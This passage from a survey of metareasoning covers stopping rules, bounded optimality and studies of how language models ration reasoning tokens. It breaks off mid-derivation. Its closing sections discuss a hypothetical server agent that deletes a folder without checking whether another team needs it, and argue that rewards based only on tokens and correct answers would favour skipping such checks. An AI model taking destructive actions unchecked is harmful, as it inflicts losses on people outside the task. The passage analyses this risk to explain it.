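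Adding the quality of the diagnosis to the quality of the repair plan gives credit for a careful plan even when the diagnosis is wrong. To avoid this, Zilberstein uses conditional performance profiles, which record how good a module's output tends to be for each combination of running time and input quality. For example, a speech recognizer might first classify the speaker's accent, then propose several possible sentences, then check which of them make linguistic sense. Extra time spent classifying the accent is useful only as much as it improves the final choice of sentence.

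Finding the best way to divide time among the modules of a large system is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Zilberstein's shortcut is to work out the best division for a small group of modules, treat the group as a single module with its own profile, and repeat until the whole system is one module. This gives the best answer in a reasonable time if better inputs always lead to better outputs, each module has only a few inputs, and no two modules use the same intermediate result. If two modules share a result, time spent on it helps both, so the shortcut can no longer optimize them separately.

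### Checking progress along the way

A profile describes an algorithm's average progress, but on a particular day the route program may find a good route in seconds or get stuck. Hansen and Zilberstein let the thinker check its current answer and reconsider whether to stop. Their method needs a more detailed profile, which gives the probability of reaching each level of quality after a given amount of further work, based on the current quality.

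Suppose the vans must leave within three minutes, and each minute of waiting costs $12. The program's current route saves $40. Each minute, the program has an even chance of improving a $40 route to a $60 one, and an even chance of improving a $60 route to a $100 one. No route saves more than $100. A myopic dispatcher stops immediately, because another minute would add only $10 on average but cost $12.

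Hansen and Zilberstein find the best policy by dynamic programming, which means solving the last decision first and working backward. In each state, the value V is the larger of what the thinker gets by stopping and what it can expect by continuing:

V(q, t) = max{ U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) V(q′, t + Δt) }.

Here Δt is one period of work, and the sum runs over every quality q′ that the period might produce. The table shows the results for the vans, leaving out the cost of minutes already spent:

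| Minutes used | With a $40 route | With a $60 route | With a $100 route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | stop, $40 | continue, $68 | stop, $100 |
| 1 | continue, $42 | continue, $72 | cannot happen yet |
| 0 | continue, $45 | not the starting route | not the starting route |

Whether to stop depends on both the quality of the current route and the time elapsed. A dispatcher with a $40 route should continue after one minute but stop after two, because there is no longer time to make both improvements. Deciding this way throughout is worth $45, compared with $40 for stopping immediately and $41.50 for running the full three minutes, which is the best fixed running time.

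The myopic rule fails here because the second improvement is bigger than the first. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the rule is optimal if expected gains never grow as the answer improves, delay never becomes less harmful, and applying the rule takes negligible time. They cite an algorithm for calculating probabilities, studied by Horvitz and Breese, that violates the first condition because its answer barely improves for a while and then improves substantially.

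Checking may take time or effort, for instance if someone has to compare the new route with the road closures. Hansen and Zilberstein's policy therefore specifies how long to run the algorithm before the next check, and whether to check at all before acting. If a check costs $2, the dispatcher should run the program for two minutes and then check once, a plan worth $43. Checking after the first minute would be a waste because the dispatcher should continue whatever the result. If a check costs more than $3.50, the dispatcher should run the program for the full three minutes without checking.

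A computer can work out such a policy in advance and store it as a table, so using it takes almost no time. But the method assumes that the thinker can measure the quality of its current solution and needs nothing else to predict further progress. A route of 260 miles is nearly perfect if the shortest possible route is 250 miles, but poor if the shortest is 100. The shortest length isn't known until the problem is solved, so the program has to use an estimate or a bound.

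The stored profile can also mislead. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018) point out in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* that compiling one often means solving more than a thousand sample problems, which may not resemble the problem at hand. Their method replaces the profile with a curve fitted to the algorithm's progress so far on the current problem. It extends the curve and stops the algorithm when no later point has a higher predicted net value.

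They tested this on finding short routes through 50 to 90 cities. Their method fell short of the best achievable net value by 1.1% to 1.6%, and Hansen and Zilberstein's fell short by 1.8% to 3.7%. The myopic versions fell short by 14% to 37% and 34% to 57%, respectively. Hansen and Zilberstein's policy is provably optimal when its profile is exact, so its larger losses come from errors in the profile, including those from sorting quality and time into a few bins.

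Svegliato and colleagues also ran their method on a robot that had to cross an office full of boxes. The longer the robot planned, the less likely its path was to hit something. When the researchers set a low penalty for each second of planning, the robot went around the boxes, and when they set a high one, it drove between them. In both cases the robot followed its utility function, so the safety of the path depended on the penalty the researchers had chosen.

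### When the world moves during the thinking

A drone that plans in midair drifts in the wind while it thinks, so a fixed penalty per second describes its delay poorly. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) treat thinking as one of the actions an agent can take. At each step, the agent either follows its current plan or does nothing and thinks. Doing nothing has its usual consequences, so the wind may carry the drone somewhere else by the time it has a better plan.

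Solving this problem exactly could require running the planning algorithm to the end before deciding whether to run it, so Lin and colleagues approximate the solution. Their planner keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of reaching the goal through each available action and recommends the action with the lowest limit. More thinking lowers these limits. To predict the effect of the next round of thinking, the method assumes that each limit will fall by some fraction of its last fall. It assumes that this fraction is the same for every action and that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely.

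Suppose the limits are 50 for going left and 52 for going right, and the last round of thinking lowered them by 1 and 6. If the next round repeats more than 40% of those falls, going right will become better. The chance to switch is worth 0.9 on average across all possible fractions of those falls. If the agent stays in place while it thinks, it should think again only if another round would set it back by less than 0.9. If the wind will move it, the method does this calculation for the places where it may end up. Like the myopic policy, the method assumes that the next round will be the last, although the agent repeats the calculation at every step.

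Lin and colleagues tested the method in four simulated worlds, each a grid of 100 by 100 cells with strong winds. In the first, the agent stays in place while it thinks. The wind helps it almost everywhere except in the column that contains both the start and the goal, so the straight route is very slow. The agent's initial plan incurs roughly ten times the total penalty of the best one, but the agent can find the detour with a little thinking. The method beat simple alternatives, such as thinking for a fixed number of rounds at the start, even when the researchers gave those alternatives the best settings. In the second world, the penalties for thinking and moving are both about ten times as high at the starting point as elsewhere. The agent thought there for one round, moved away, and did the rest of its thinking where the penalty was lower.

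In the third world, the wind moves the agent while it thinks, and almost everywhere it blows away from the goal. The initial plan has an expected cost of 251, compared with 66 for the best possible plan, so thinking could help a lot. The method did well in many runs but gained little overall, because in some runs the agent thought for slightly too long and drifted into a cell it had never visited. It had no record there of how fast its limits were falling, and the method's rule for that situation was to think for another round. During that round, the wind carried it into another unfamiliar cell, where the same rule applied. Thinking for one to three rounds at the start and never again was close to optimal.

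The fourth world is the same except that the wind along the top row blows toward the goal. An agent that has drifted off course can use this wind to get back, and the method did much better there. Both versions of the agent could misjudge how long to think, but in the third world the mistake was very hard to undo. Lin and colleagues also tried looking several rounds ahead, which might have prevented such mistakes, but errors in the predictions accumulated and performance was poor.

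An agent can keep acting while it thinks. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) gave a game-playing program a fast policy that chooses a move in about two milliseconds. The fast policy keeps playing while a slower search looks for a better move. The search accounts for the moves the fast policy will make in the meantime, so it plans for the state the game will be in when its own move takes effect. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, sets how many frames each search lasts.

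In real-time Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, this program outscored versions that always spent the same number of frames searching. All of them searched the same amount per frame, so the advantage came from choosing when to wait for a better move. The learned policy also did better in Hex and Go played against a clock, where the board stays still and thinking only uses up the player's time.

An agent trained in an environment that pauses while it thinks has no reason to learn when to stop thinking and act. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model on versions of Frogger and Snake that paused while it reasoned. When the games instead advanced every 50 tokens, the model lost at least 97% of its reward, while a model trained under gradually increasing time pressure lost 18% on the same tasks.

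## Does thinking about thinking cost too much?

Choosing which computation to run is itself a computation, and it uses time the agent could have spent on the problem. Dean and Boddy assumed this time was negligible, and for the tornado manager it nearly was. The regress problem arises when choosing takes longer, because the agent then seems to need another decision about how long to spend choosing, then another about how long to spend on that, and so on.

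Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) state the problem algebraically in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. A perfectly rational agent looks for the policy π with the highest utility, U(π). If there are too many policies to check, the agent can subtract a penalty C(π) for the effort of evaluating each one, and maximize U(π) − C(π) instead. But this difference is itself a function of π, U′(π), so the agent again faces a problem of perfect optimization over the same policies, usually a harder one. Evaluating U′ also takes effort, so the agent should maximize U′(π) − C′(π), which raises the same problem again, and so on without end.

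They conclude that an agent can't fully account for its own resources for deliberation. They object to metareasoning as a definition of what a limited agent ought to do, but not as a technique.

The economist Barton Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, defends the definition. Suppose someone can take either $100 or a mystery prize, which is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. They could also try to work out whether the number is prime, or buy a book of algorithms to help them decide how to work it out. Each new option brings new uncertainty and new ways to resolve it. Lipman proves that if a theorist keeps adding options, continuing past every finite level, the process eventually reaches a set that already contains every way of thinking further about its own members. The theorist can then assume without contradiction that the agent takes whichever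 option in that set looks best to it, and the agent doesn't have to work through the levels itself.

That makes the assumption consistent, but it doesn't give a limited agent any way to find the best option. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, doubts that such models describe the problems limited agents face. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement may think about which method to use, but has no list of all the ways to think about methods. Thorstad adds that each further level quickly takes more effort to solve, while the benefits soon shrink. That is a good reason to stop after a level or two. *Defeasible Decisions*, which calls the question of when one has thought enough "Hamlet's problem", accepts that the highest level of reasoning will be less than optimal.

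### How hard is the choice itself?

Even one level of metareasoning can be too hard to do perfectly. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proves this for three choices that most metareasoning systems have to make in some form.

One is how to divide time among several anytime algorithms, even when the agent knows exactly how each will improve. Their example is a newspaper company that has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. In a smaller version, a program needs 6 minutes of setup for city A, after which it saves $10 a minute, up to $100. Cities B and C each need 5 minutes of setup, after which the program saves $10 a minute, up to $70 in each. The table shows the most it can save by working on different cities:

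| Minutes available | A only | A and B | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $100 | $50 | $60 |
| 24 | $100 | $130 | $140 |
| 26 | $100 | $150 | $140 |

With 16 minutes, the program should work only on A. With 24, it should work on B and C instead, and with 26, on A and either B or C. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone with a bag of limited capacity must choose the most valuable set of items that will fit. The setup time acts as an item's weight and the possible saving as its value. Conitzer and Sandholm show how to turn any knapsack problem into a problem like this one, which makes dividing the time NP-complete.

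This result is weaker than it may sound. If returns diminish from the first minute, the program can give each minute to the city that gains most from it. Conitzer and Sandholm answer that returns don't always diminish this way, because many algorithms need a setup phase, and a route program may stall and then speed up again when it tries a different kind of change. But they note that their proof establishes only "weak" NP-completeness, which leaves room for methods that are fast unless the numbers are very large. With 26 one-minute steps, a program can find the answer by filling in a small table of the best saving for each number of minutes.

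Their next problem is which option to examine first. A robot can dig at one of three sites, or not dig, which is worth 1. The first site has a one-in-eight chance of containing gold, worth 5. The second has an even chance of containing silver, worth 3, and the third has an even chance of containing copper, worth 2. Digging and finding nothing is worth 0. The silver test takes 3 units of time, and the gold and copper tests take 2 each. With 5 units, the robot should test for silver first. If there is silver, it should use the remaining time to test for gold, since finding copper could no longer change its choice. If there isn't, it should test for copper.

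Finding the right first test is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. This is true even when the agent can test each option at most once and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. Conitzer and Sandholm have no proof that the general problem is in NP, so it may be harder than NP-complete problems.

The third problem is choosing which questions the agent should ask to find out what situation it is in. A robot comes to a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2 and jumping a hole is worth 1, but a wrong guess destroys the robot, so it should walk away unless it is certain. If it has time for one question, it should check whether it is indoors, because no other single question could identify the gap. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something into the gap and listening for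 it to land. The result shows which question to ask next, though it can't identify the gap by itself. Starting this way is worth 5/12, compared with at most 1/3 for any other first question.

Choosing the questions is NP-hard even if each situation allows only one answer to each question. In general it is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists expect the hardest of these problems to take longer than NP-complete ones.

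These results cover worst cases and exact answers, for agents with a fixed limit on thinking. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open what happens when, instead of a fixed limit, each step of thinking reduces the agent's utility, and they say they are not arguing against metareasoning. An agent can often avoid the difficulty by settling for a nearly optimal choice, as the agent using the blinkered policy did when choosing between options.

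### Doing the expensive part in advance

In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) include three things in the total time budget: the time spent on metareasoning, the time spent carrying out the solution, and a small constant for working out how to divide time between the two.

Suppose an agent spends m seconds choosing a search method, and the search then takes 100/m seconds. The total, m + 100/m, is lowest when m is 10, which gives 20 seconds. The agent can find this by taking a square root, which is so quick that there is no need to consider whether it is worth the time.

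The calculation is quick because the agent already knows how much choosing carefully will shorten the search. If the search takes 400/m seconds after m seconds of choosing, the agent should spend 20 seconds choosing and finish in 40 seconds total. An agent that still spends 10 seconds choosing will take 50. The agent may need many trials to learn the right figure, and the constant in the formula doesn't include the time those trials take.

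Learning a metalevel policy in advance, as Callaway and colleagues' method does, has the same advantage and weakness. Choosing a computation is then quick, but the learned weights may be wrong for problems unlike the practice ones. Automated machine-learning tools, which search for a good learning algorithm for a given data set, also rely on past experience. For example, auto-sklearn starts with algorithms that did well on earlier data sets. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) write in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* that existing tools don't seem to allocate their effort in a provably optimal way.

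### Choosing a program instead of a thought

Russell and Subramanian think it is a mistake to ask for the best deliberation in each case, since there may be no program that can provide it. They turn instead to bounded optimality, the property that Russell and Wefald were already seeking, and define it exactly. An agent is bounded optimal if its program is

l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>l ∈ L</sub> V(l, M, E),

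where L is the set of programs that machine M can run, E is the set of environments the agent may face, and V is the average utility that results from running program l there. Any time the program spends thinking about its own thinking already counts against it, because a program that dithers gets a lower score. So there is no further level to add.

For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> different programs. Most of them can't play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score under tournament rules. That program is bounded optimal even if the way it uses the clock looks arbitrary.

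This ends the regress for the agent, but the designer still has to find the program. Russell and Subramanian say they are "not yet ready to announce" the one for chess, but they find it for a much simpler machine that reads zip codes on letters. The machine can run any of 40 neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. Letters arrive at random intervals, and the machine has to act on its best answer so far when the next one arrives. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks scored about 7% more per second than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable.

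A designer can also learn the program from experience. Suppose each learned network is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of a network's accuracy is off by at most ε<sub>q</sub>. Russell and Subramanian prove that the resulting program falls short of the optimal one by at most ε + 2ε<sub>q</sub>. If ε is 0.02 and ε<sub>q</sub> is 0.01, for example, the shortfall is at most 0.04. The bound counts ε<sub>q</sub> twice because the designer may underrate the right sequence and overrate the wrong one. The proof assumes that future letters will be like past ones.

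For more complicated agents, Russell and Subramanian propose a looser standard called asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if there is some number k such that, on a machine k times as fast, the program does at least as well as any rival on the original machine. The comparison uses worst-case performance and must hold in every environment above a certain complexity. If k is 3, a designer can make up for the program's flaws by buying a computer three times as fast. But a program that needs a machine a billion times as fast also meets the definition, so the standard is useful only when k is small.

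They also prove that one program can meet the standard for many different deadlines and penalties for delay. It combines separate programs, one for each deadline, using Russell and Zilberstein's doubling method. If each is optimal for its own deadline, the combined program needs a machine four times as fast. It also needs a signal when time runs out, or a target quality at which to stop, so whoever sets the target must still solve part of the stopping problem.

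Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that their agents are very simple and that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for larger ones. An agent that keeps learning may not have a stable best program.

### Building the limit into the objective

Ortega and colleagues start from an agent that never decides how long to think. It tries to maximize its utility, runs out of resources at a moment it couldn't predict, and acts on what it has. To an observer, it looks as if the agent had traded utility against the cost of deliberation, although it never calculated the trade-off. The observer can describe the agent as maximizing

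Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

Here Q(x) is the probability that the agent would choose x without deliberating, and P(x) is the probability that it chooses x afterward. The second sum measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from its initial tendencies, and a higher α means it can move further. The best P(x) is proportional to Q(x)e<sup>αU(x)</sup>. When α is 0, the agent follows its initial tendencies, and as α grows, it becomes almost certain to choose the best option.

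The agent can reach these probabilities by drawing options at random from Q. It always accepts the best option, and accepts an option that is worse by d with probability e<sup>−αd</sup>. If it rejects an option, it draws again. Suppose the agent clearing space on a server can delete a folder immediately or look for a backup first, and looking first is better by 1. The table shows how often it looks first and how many draws it needs on average:

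| α | Looks first, if Q is 10% | Draws | Looks first, if Q is 1% | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1 | 23% | 2.3 | 3% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 69% | 6.9 | 17% | 17 |
| 5 | 94% | 9.4 | 60% | 60 |

The formula is itself a utility minus a cost, so Ortega and colleagues' objection to metareasoning may seem to apply to it too. They answer that the agent only draws options and accepts or rejects them, without optimizing the formula. But then α describes the agent's limits, not whether it should have thought for longer. The agent also has to know how good the best possible option would be to determine how readily to accept a worse one.

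A more serious difficulty is that the cost measures information, not time. Going from 50% confidence to certainty takes one bit, whether you are checking if a 500-digit number is even or if it is prime. The first check requires only the last digit, while the second takes substantial calculation. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how their cost relates to running time or memory.

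### What habits of attention leave out

Any real agent has to stop choosing how to think at some point and rely on a habit, such as a formula, a learned policy or a tendency to consider some options first. A habit can save time but still leave out something important. If the server agent's initial chance of looking for a backup is 1%, it needs about 60 draws on average to raise that chance to 60%. If the initial chance is zero, it will never look, however high α is.

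Thorstad gives the example of someone who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This is often a sensible way to choose, but it rules out an excellent $100 room six miles away and ignores rewards programs, however generous, because they aren't among the criteria.

For an artificial agent, the list depends on what its designers or its training rewarded. In Russell and Subramanian's theory, the utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the program need not represent it. A mail sorter optimized for correctly sorted letters per second will spend no extra time on a letter from a hospital, because the letter counts the same as a catalog in the score. If training scored the server agent only on space freed and tokens used, deleting a folder that somebody needed would score as well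 as deleting a useless one. Looking for a backup would use tokens and could only lower the score, so training would favor an agent that never looked.

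## Do language models ration their thinking well?

Training mostly determines how long a reasoning model thinks. Developers usually reward such a model for correct final answers, which gives it no incentive to be brief. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) added that incentive by penalizing every token of reasoning.

They treat each token as a computation and each possible answer as an action. The model's beliefs are the probabilities it gives to the answers. Suppose the model writes n tokens of reasoning z about a question x, and the correct answer is y. The reward for that reasoning is

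log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x) − γn.

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer, and γ is the penalty per token. If γ is 0.005, for example, using 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.5. If those tokens raise the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the first two terms add up to ln 4, or about 1.39, so the reward is 0.89. If they raise it from 80% to 90%, the first two terms add up to only 0.12, so the reward is −0.38 and the model would have done better to answer immediately.

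Unlike the value of a computation, this reward scores finished reasoning against a known answer, so the model must learn from many scored examples which kinds of question benefit from more thought. The reward can also be positive for reasoning that doesn't change the model's choice. For example, raising the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 90% gains 0.41, even though the model's most likely answer was already correct.

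In training, the model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question. The researchers kept those with above-average rewards, trained the original model to imitate them, and repeated the process five times. The questions covered school science and mathematics, common sense and logic. They compared this method with STaR, an earlier one that keeps reasoning of any length if it leads to a correct answer. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters used 23% fewer tokens than with STaR, and one with 8 billion used 32% fewer. Their accuracy was the same or slightly better.

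A model could shorten its reasoning by writing less on every question, whether easy or hard. To test for this, De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions that the original model could answer without reasoning from those it couldn't. After training with a penalty on length, the smaller model used 50% fewer tokens on the easy questions than on the hard ones (72 versus 145), compared with 34% fewer under STaR. For the larger model the difference was 36% under both methods, so the penalty shortened its reasoning without making it better at adjusting length to difficulty.

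### One budget for a whole exam

A price per token applies to each question separately, but an agent with several tasks and one fixed budget faces the same problem as the newspaper company with its three cities. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models exams to test whether they can handle this problem.

Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The model saw all the questions and their point values at once, with a single limit on total reasoning tokens. It could work in any order, skip questions and come back to them. The researchers made 50 exams of each length and reused them with different question orders and point values to separate the effects of position, difficulty and reward. They roughly estimated the effort spent on each question by counting the text after its label.

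The study covered seven models: two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of Qwen3, and the Flash and Pro versions of DeepSeek-V4. The table gives rank correlations averaged over all seven. A correlation of 1 between effort and points would mean a model always spent more tokens on questions worth more, and 0 would mean points made no difference.

| Correlation | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
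|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Order of work and position | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The models mostly answered the questions in order, spent the most tokens on the early ones, and almost entirely ignored the points. They spent more tokens on harder questions, but less reliably in longer exams. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models react to difficulty once they start a question rather than planning for it. The lower correlation between difficulty and tokens in longer exams is weak evidence for that, since a model with few tokens to spend should skip some of the hardest questions.

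As the exams got longer, the models left more questions untouched. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the shortest exams and 40% in the longest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on an average of 4.5 questions in 10-question exams and 4.7 in 20-question exams.

Skipping questions can be the right choice. To check whether the models skipped the right ones, the researchers treated each exam as a knapsack problem. They had each model answer every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens per question, and recorded how many it used. A question's value density is its points divided by that number, or zero if the model got it wrong. If a model worked on six questions in an exam, the researchers compared those six with the six that had the highest density.

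In ten-question exams with random point values, the questions the models worked on overlapped by 59% with the best set in hindsight, the same as if they had chosen at random. They overlapped by 76% with the earliest questions. About a third of all reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with a much larger token budget. A model can't be sure which questions it will fail until it tries them, so the comparison with hindsight is demanding. But even a rough sense of which questions were worth many points and needed little reasoning should have led to better choices than chance.

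Telling the models to plan their token use helped them reach more questions. In the longest exams, the share reached by the five smaller models rose from 40% to 54%. But the models still worked through the questions in page order, and the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. They spread their tokens more evenly but did not direct them toward the questions worth the most points. A hint that they could skip questions had a smaller effect, and a hint to recheck answers had no effect or made things slightly worse.

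Question order mattered most when the easiest questions carried the most points. A model that starts at the top does well if those questions come first. When the hardest and least valuable questions came first, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower on average. Most of the smaller models scored about the same either way. One of them, Qwen3-32B, tended to work from the bottom up, though its score hardly changed.

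Fan and colleagues also gave each question its own prompt and an equal share of the budget. With 5 questions, the models did 2.6 points better when they divided the budget themselves. With 20, all seven models did worse when they divided it themselves, by 5 points on average. Some of that loss may come from having 20 questions in one prompt, which can be confusing however the model divides its tokens. In a shorter test, four of the models had to predict what small computer programs would return, and they worked through the problems in almost exactly the order they appeared on the page.

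The exams included none of the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and no results for stronger models seem to have appeared since Fan and colleagues published theirs in August 2026. There is some evidence on the simpler question of how much a higher effort setting improves a stronger model's accuracy. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), by Wani, Dholakia and Ellison of Lenovo, which sells servers, reports that moving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from its "high" setting to "xhigh" raised its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions by 0.3 percentage points. The paper's figures imply that it used about 70% more tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Returns clearly diminish at these settings, but whether 0.3 points is worth the extra tokens depends on how serious a mistake would be. Because the user chose the setting, the result is also weak evidence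 of how GPT-5.5 would divide a budget of its own.

### Deciding before the reasoning starts

One remedy is to make the model estimate how many tokens a problem will take before starting on it. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a small 1.5-billion-parameter model to put a label in front of each solution. Three of the labels give the model's estimate of the solution's length, which can be fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512. The fourth means the model will skip the problem.

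The researchers first had the model attempt each problem several times. They kept the correct solutions, labeled each with its length, and gave the skip label to problems the model never solved. Then they used reinforcement learning on sets of three problems that shared a budget of 1,024 tokens. The model earned one point for each problem if both its answer and its predicted length were correct. Skipping earned no points, so it helped only by leaving tokens for later problems.

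The table shows average scores out of 3 on test papers that put harder problems earlier. The problems ranged from school word problems to problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

| Model | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original small model | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Same two training stages, without length predictions | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| ROI-Reasoning | 1.12 | 0.93 |
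| GPT-4o-mini | 1.27 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

At the budget used in training, predicting the length didn't help, and the whole improvement came from practice at giving correct answers within the limit. The predictions did help when the researchers halved the budget without retraining, and the small model then beat two much larger ones that had only been told to budget. In these tests, the model had to take the problems in order without going back, and every problem was worth one point. Zhao and colleagues show that a model can learn to save tokens for later, but their main results don't address the exam study's finding that models ignored how many points a problem was worth.

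In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) let the model choose how much to reason by starting its response with NoThink, Short or Long. In training, a correct answer that took 256 tokens received a reward of 1.25 in NoThink, 1.18 in Short and 1.00 in Long. The rewards for NoThink and Short shrank as the answer got longer, so NoThink gave the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, Short up to about 3,000, and Long after that. An answer that exceeded its mode's limit counted as wrong.

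On a standard set of 500 competition problems, the trained model used 41% fewer tokens than the original, and its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. It chose NoThink mostly for the easiest problems and Long mostly for the hardest. As one would want, it saved more on easier school problems (76% of the tokens) than on the AIME (12%). This was a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only on mathematics.

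An earlier attempt with two modes failed because the model soon settled on one mode for every problem. The task was to combine a few numbers to reach a target. Kassenaar and colleagues explain that correct solutions on this task took about 300 tokens, and that using more tokens rarely turned a failed attempt into a correct one. A model can learn when to think longer only from problems where thinking longer changes the result.

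### Watching the reasoning as it runs

A model that picks its mode with its first word is committed from the start, like a contract algorithm. Two other methods from 2026 check progress along the way, like Hansen and Zilberstein's policy.

*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model, the controller, to supervise another model's reasoning. The reasoning model pauses at the ends of paragraphs, and the controller reads what it has written so far. The controller can let the model continue or tell it to be more concise, skip to the necessary steps, or stop and answer. The controller gives these instructions by adding a short piece of text, so the reasoning model needs no retraining.

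The controller receives a reward of −1 for a wrong answer, regardless of length. For a correct answer it receives 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 if the attempt is shorter than the other correct attempts at the same problem. A slow correct answer therefore always scores higher than a quick wrong one.

The controller raised the average accuracy of the reasoning model used in its training from 53.3% to 59.0% on four sets of mathematics and science questions, with 47% fewer tokens. It also worked on models it had not trained with. Qwen3-14B's average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.1% with about half as many tokens. Shorter reasoning can be more accurate because a model sometimes reaches the right answer, continues reasoning, and then changes to a wrong one.

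Rewarding short answers too heavily can reduce accuracy. When Wen and colleagues doubled the maximum bonus for short answers, accuracy on the 500 competition problems fell from 88.0% to 82.0%, below the 85.2% the model got with no controller. On 30 AIME problems, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 30.7%.

They also tried newer general-purpose models as controllers, without training them for it. All five lowered accuracy on the competition problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna cut tokens by 54% but lowered accuracy to 76.4%, often because it hurried the reasoning on hard problems. On science questions, four of the five raised accuracy. These models were managing a weaker model's reasoning, which may be harder than managing their own, but these results give no reason to assume that a more capable model is automatically better at rationing thought.

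Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, use two stopping thresholds instead of a controller. After each paragraph, their method measures how confident the model is in the answer it would give now. The model stops and answers if its confidence is above the upper threshold, and gives up if its confidence is below the lower one. The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens, so the model has to keep gaining confidence to continue.

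An operator sets a limit on mistakes instead of choosing the thresholds by hand. For the upper threshold, the mistake is stopping with a wrong answer. For the lower one, it is giving up on a problem the model would have gone on to solve. The method tries many thresholds on a validation set, a sample of questions with known answers, and adds a margin to each measured error rate because the sample is small. Among the thresholds that stay within the limit, it picks the one that wastes the least reasoning. If R is the true average rate of mistakes, ε is the limit and δ is the accepted chance of failure, the guarantee is

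Pr(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

For example, if ε is 5% and δ is 10%, at least nine in ten validation sets would yield an upper threshold that produces confident wrong answers on no more than 5% of new questions.

Wang and colleagues checked this on AIME problems, using 50 for validation and the rest for testing, and repeated the split 40 times. Error rates stayed below the limit with the added margin, but many runs exceeded it when the margin was left out. The lower threshold saved the most when at least half the problems were too hard for the model. The model's confidence on those problems often never reached the upper threshold, so without the lower one it would have used its whole budget.

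The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the validation questions and that the error rate moves in one direction as a threshold changes. Choosing the two thresholds one after the other also weakens the guarantee somewhat. In a test where the validation problems needed less reasoning than the new ones, the lower threshold did not reliably stay within its error limit. The limit also applies only to the average, so a model could meet a 5% limit and still get every question of one rare kind wrong, including a kind where mistakes are especially serious.

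### What a score per token leaves out

Nearly all these methods judge a model by how many correct answers it gives for the tokens it uses. Like the mail sorter's score, that measure doesn't account for how serious a particular mistake would be. In the exam study, the models barely responded to the stakes even though these were shown as numbers next to each question, which is more information than an agent usually gets at work.

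Token counts also don't measure everything that thinking uses up. Zhao and colleagues note that their length labels don't capture delay, memory, or tool use. De Sabbata and colleagues point out that applying their reward to agents would mean penalizing tool calls too. If the reward still gave credit only for final answers, that penalty would further discourage the server agent from looking for a backup.

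The test questions are also separate from one another, and somebody else wrote them. An agent told to free up space, however, has to think to ask for itself whether a program still reads from a folder before deleting it. None of these rewards gives a model credit for raising a question that wasn't in the prompt, so a model trained on them could become very efficient and still skip a check that matters for safety.

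## Why might an efficient thinker skip safety considerations?

An agent can use its thinking time efficiently by its own measure and still skip a check that would have protected someone else. A small model illustrates how this happens. It is not a published result, and its numbers don't describe any real system.

Suppose the server agent is about to delete a folder. Deleting it is worth g, here $10. With probability p, here 1%, another team's program still reads from the folder, and the deletion will cost that team L, here $1,000. The agent counts each dollar of the team's loss as w dollars, so a w of 1 means the team's losses matter to it as much as its own gains, and a w of 0 means they don't matter at all. The agent can find out for certain whether any program uses the folder by spending k, here $1 worth of time and tokens.

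Deleting the folder without looking is worth g − pwL to the agent. Checking first, and keeping the folder if a program needs it, is worth (1 − p)g − k. The agent therefore prefers checking to acting blindly only if

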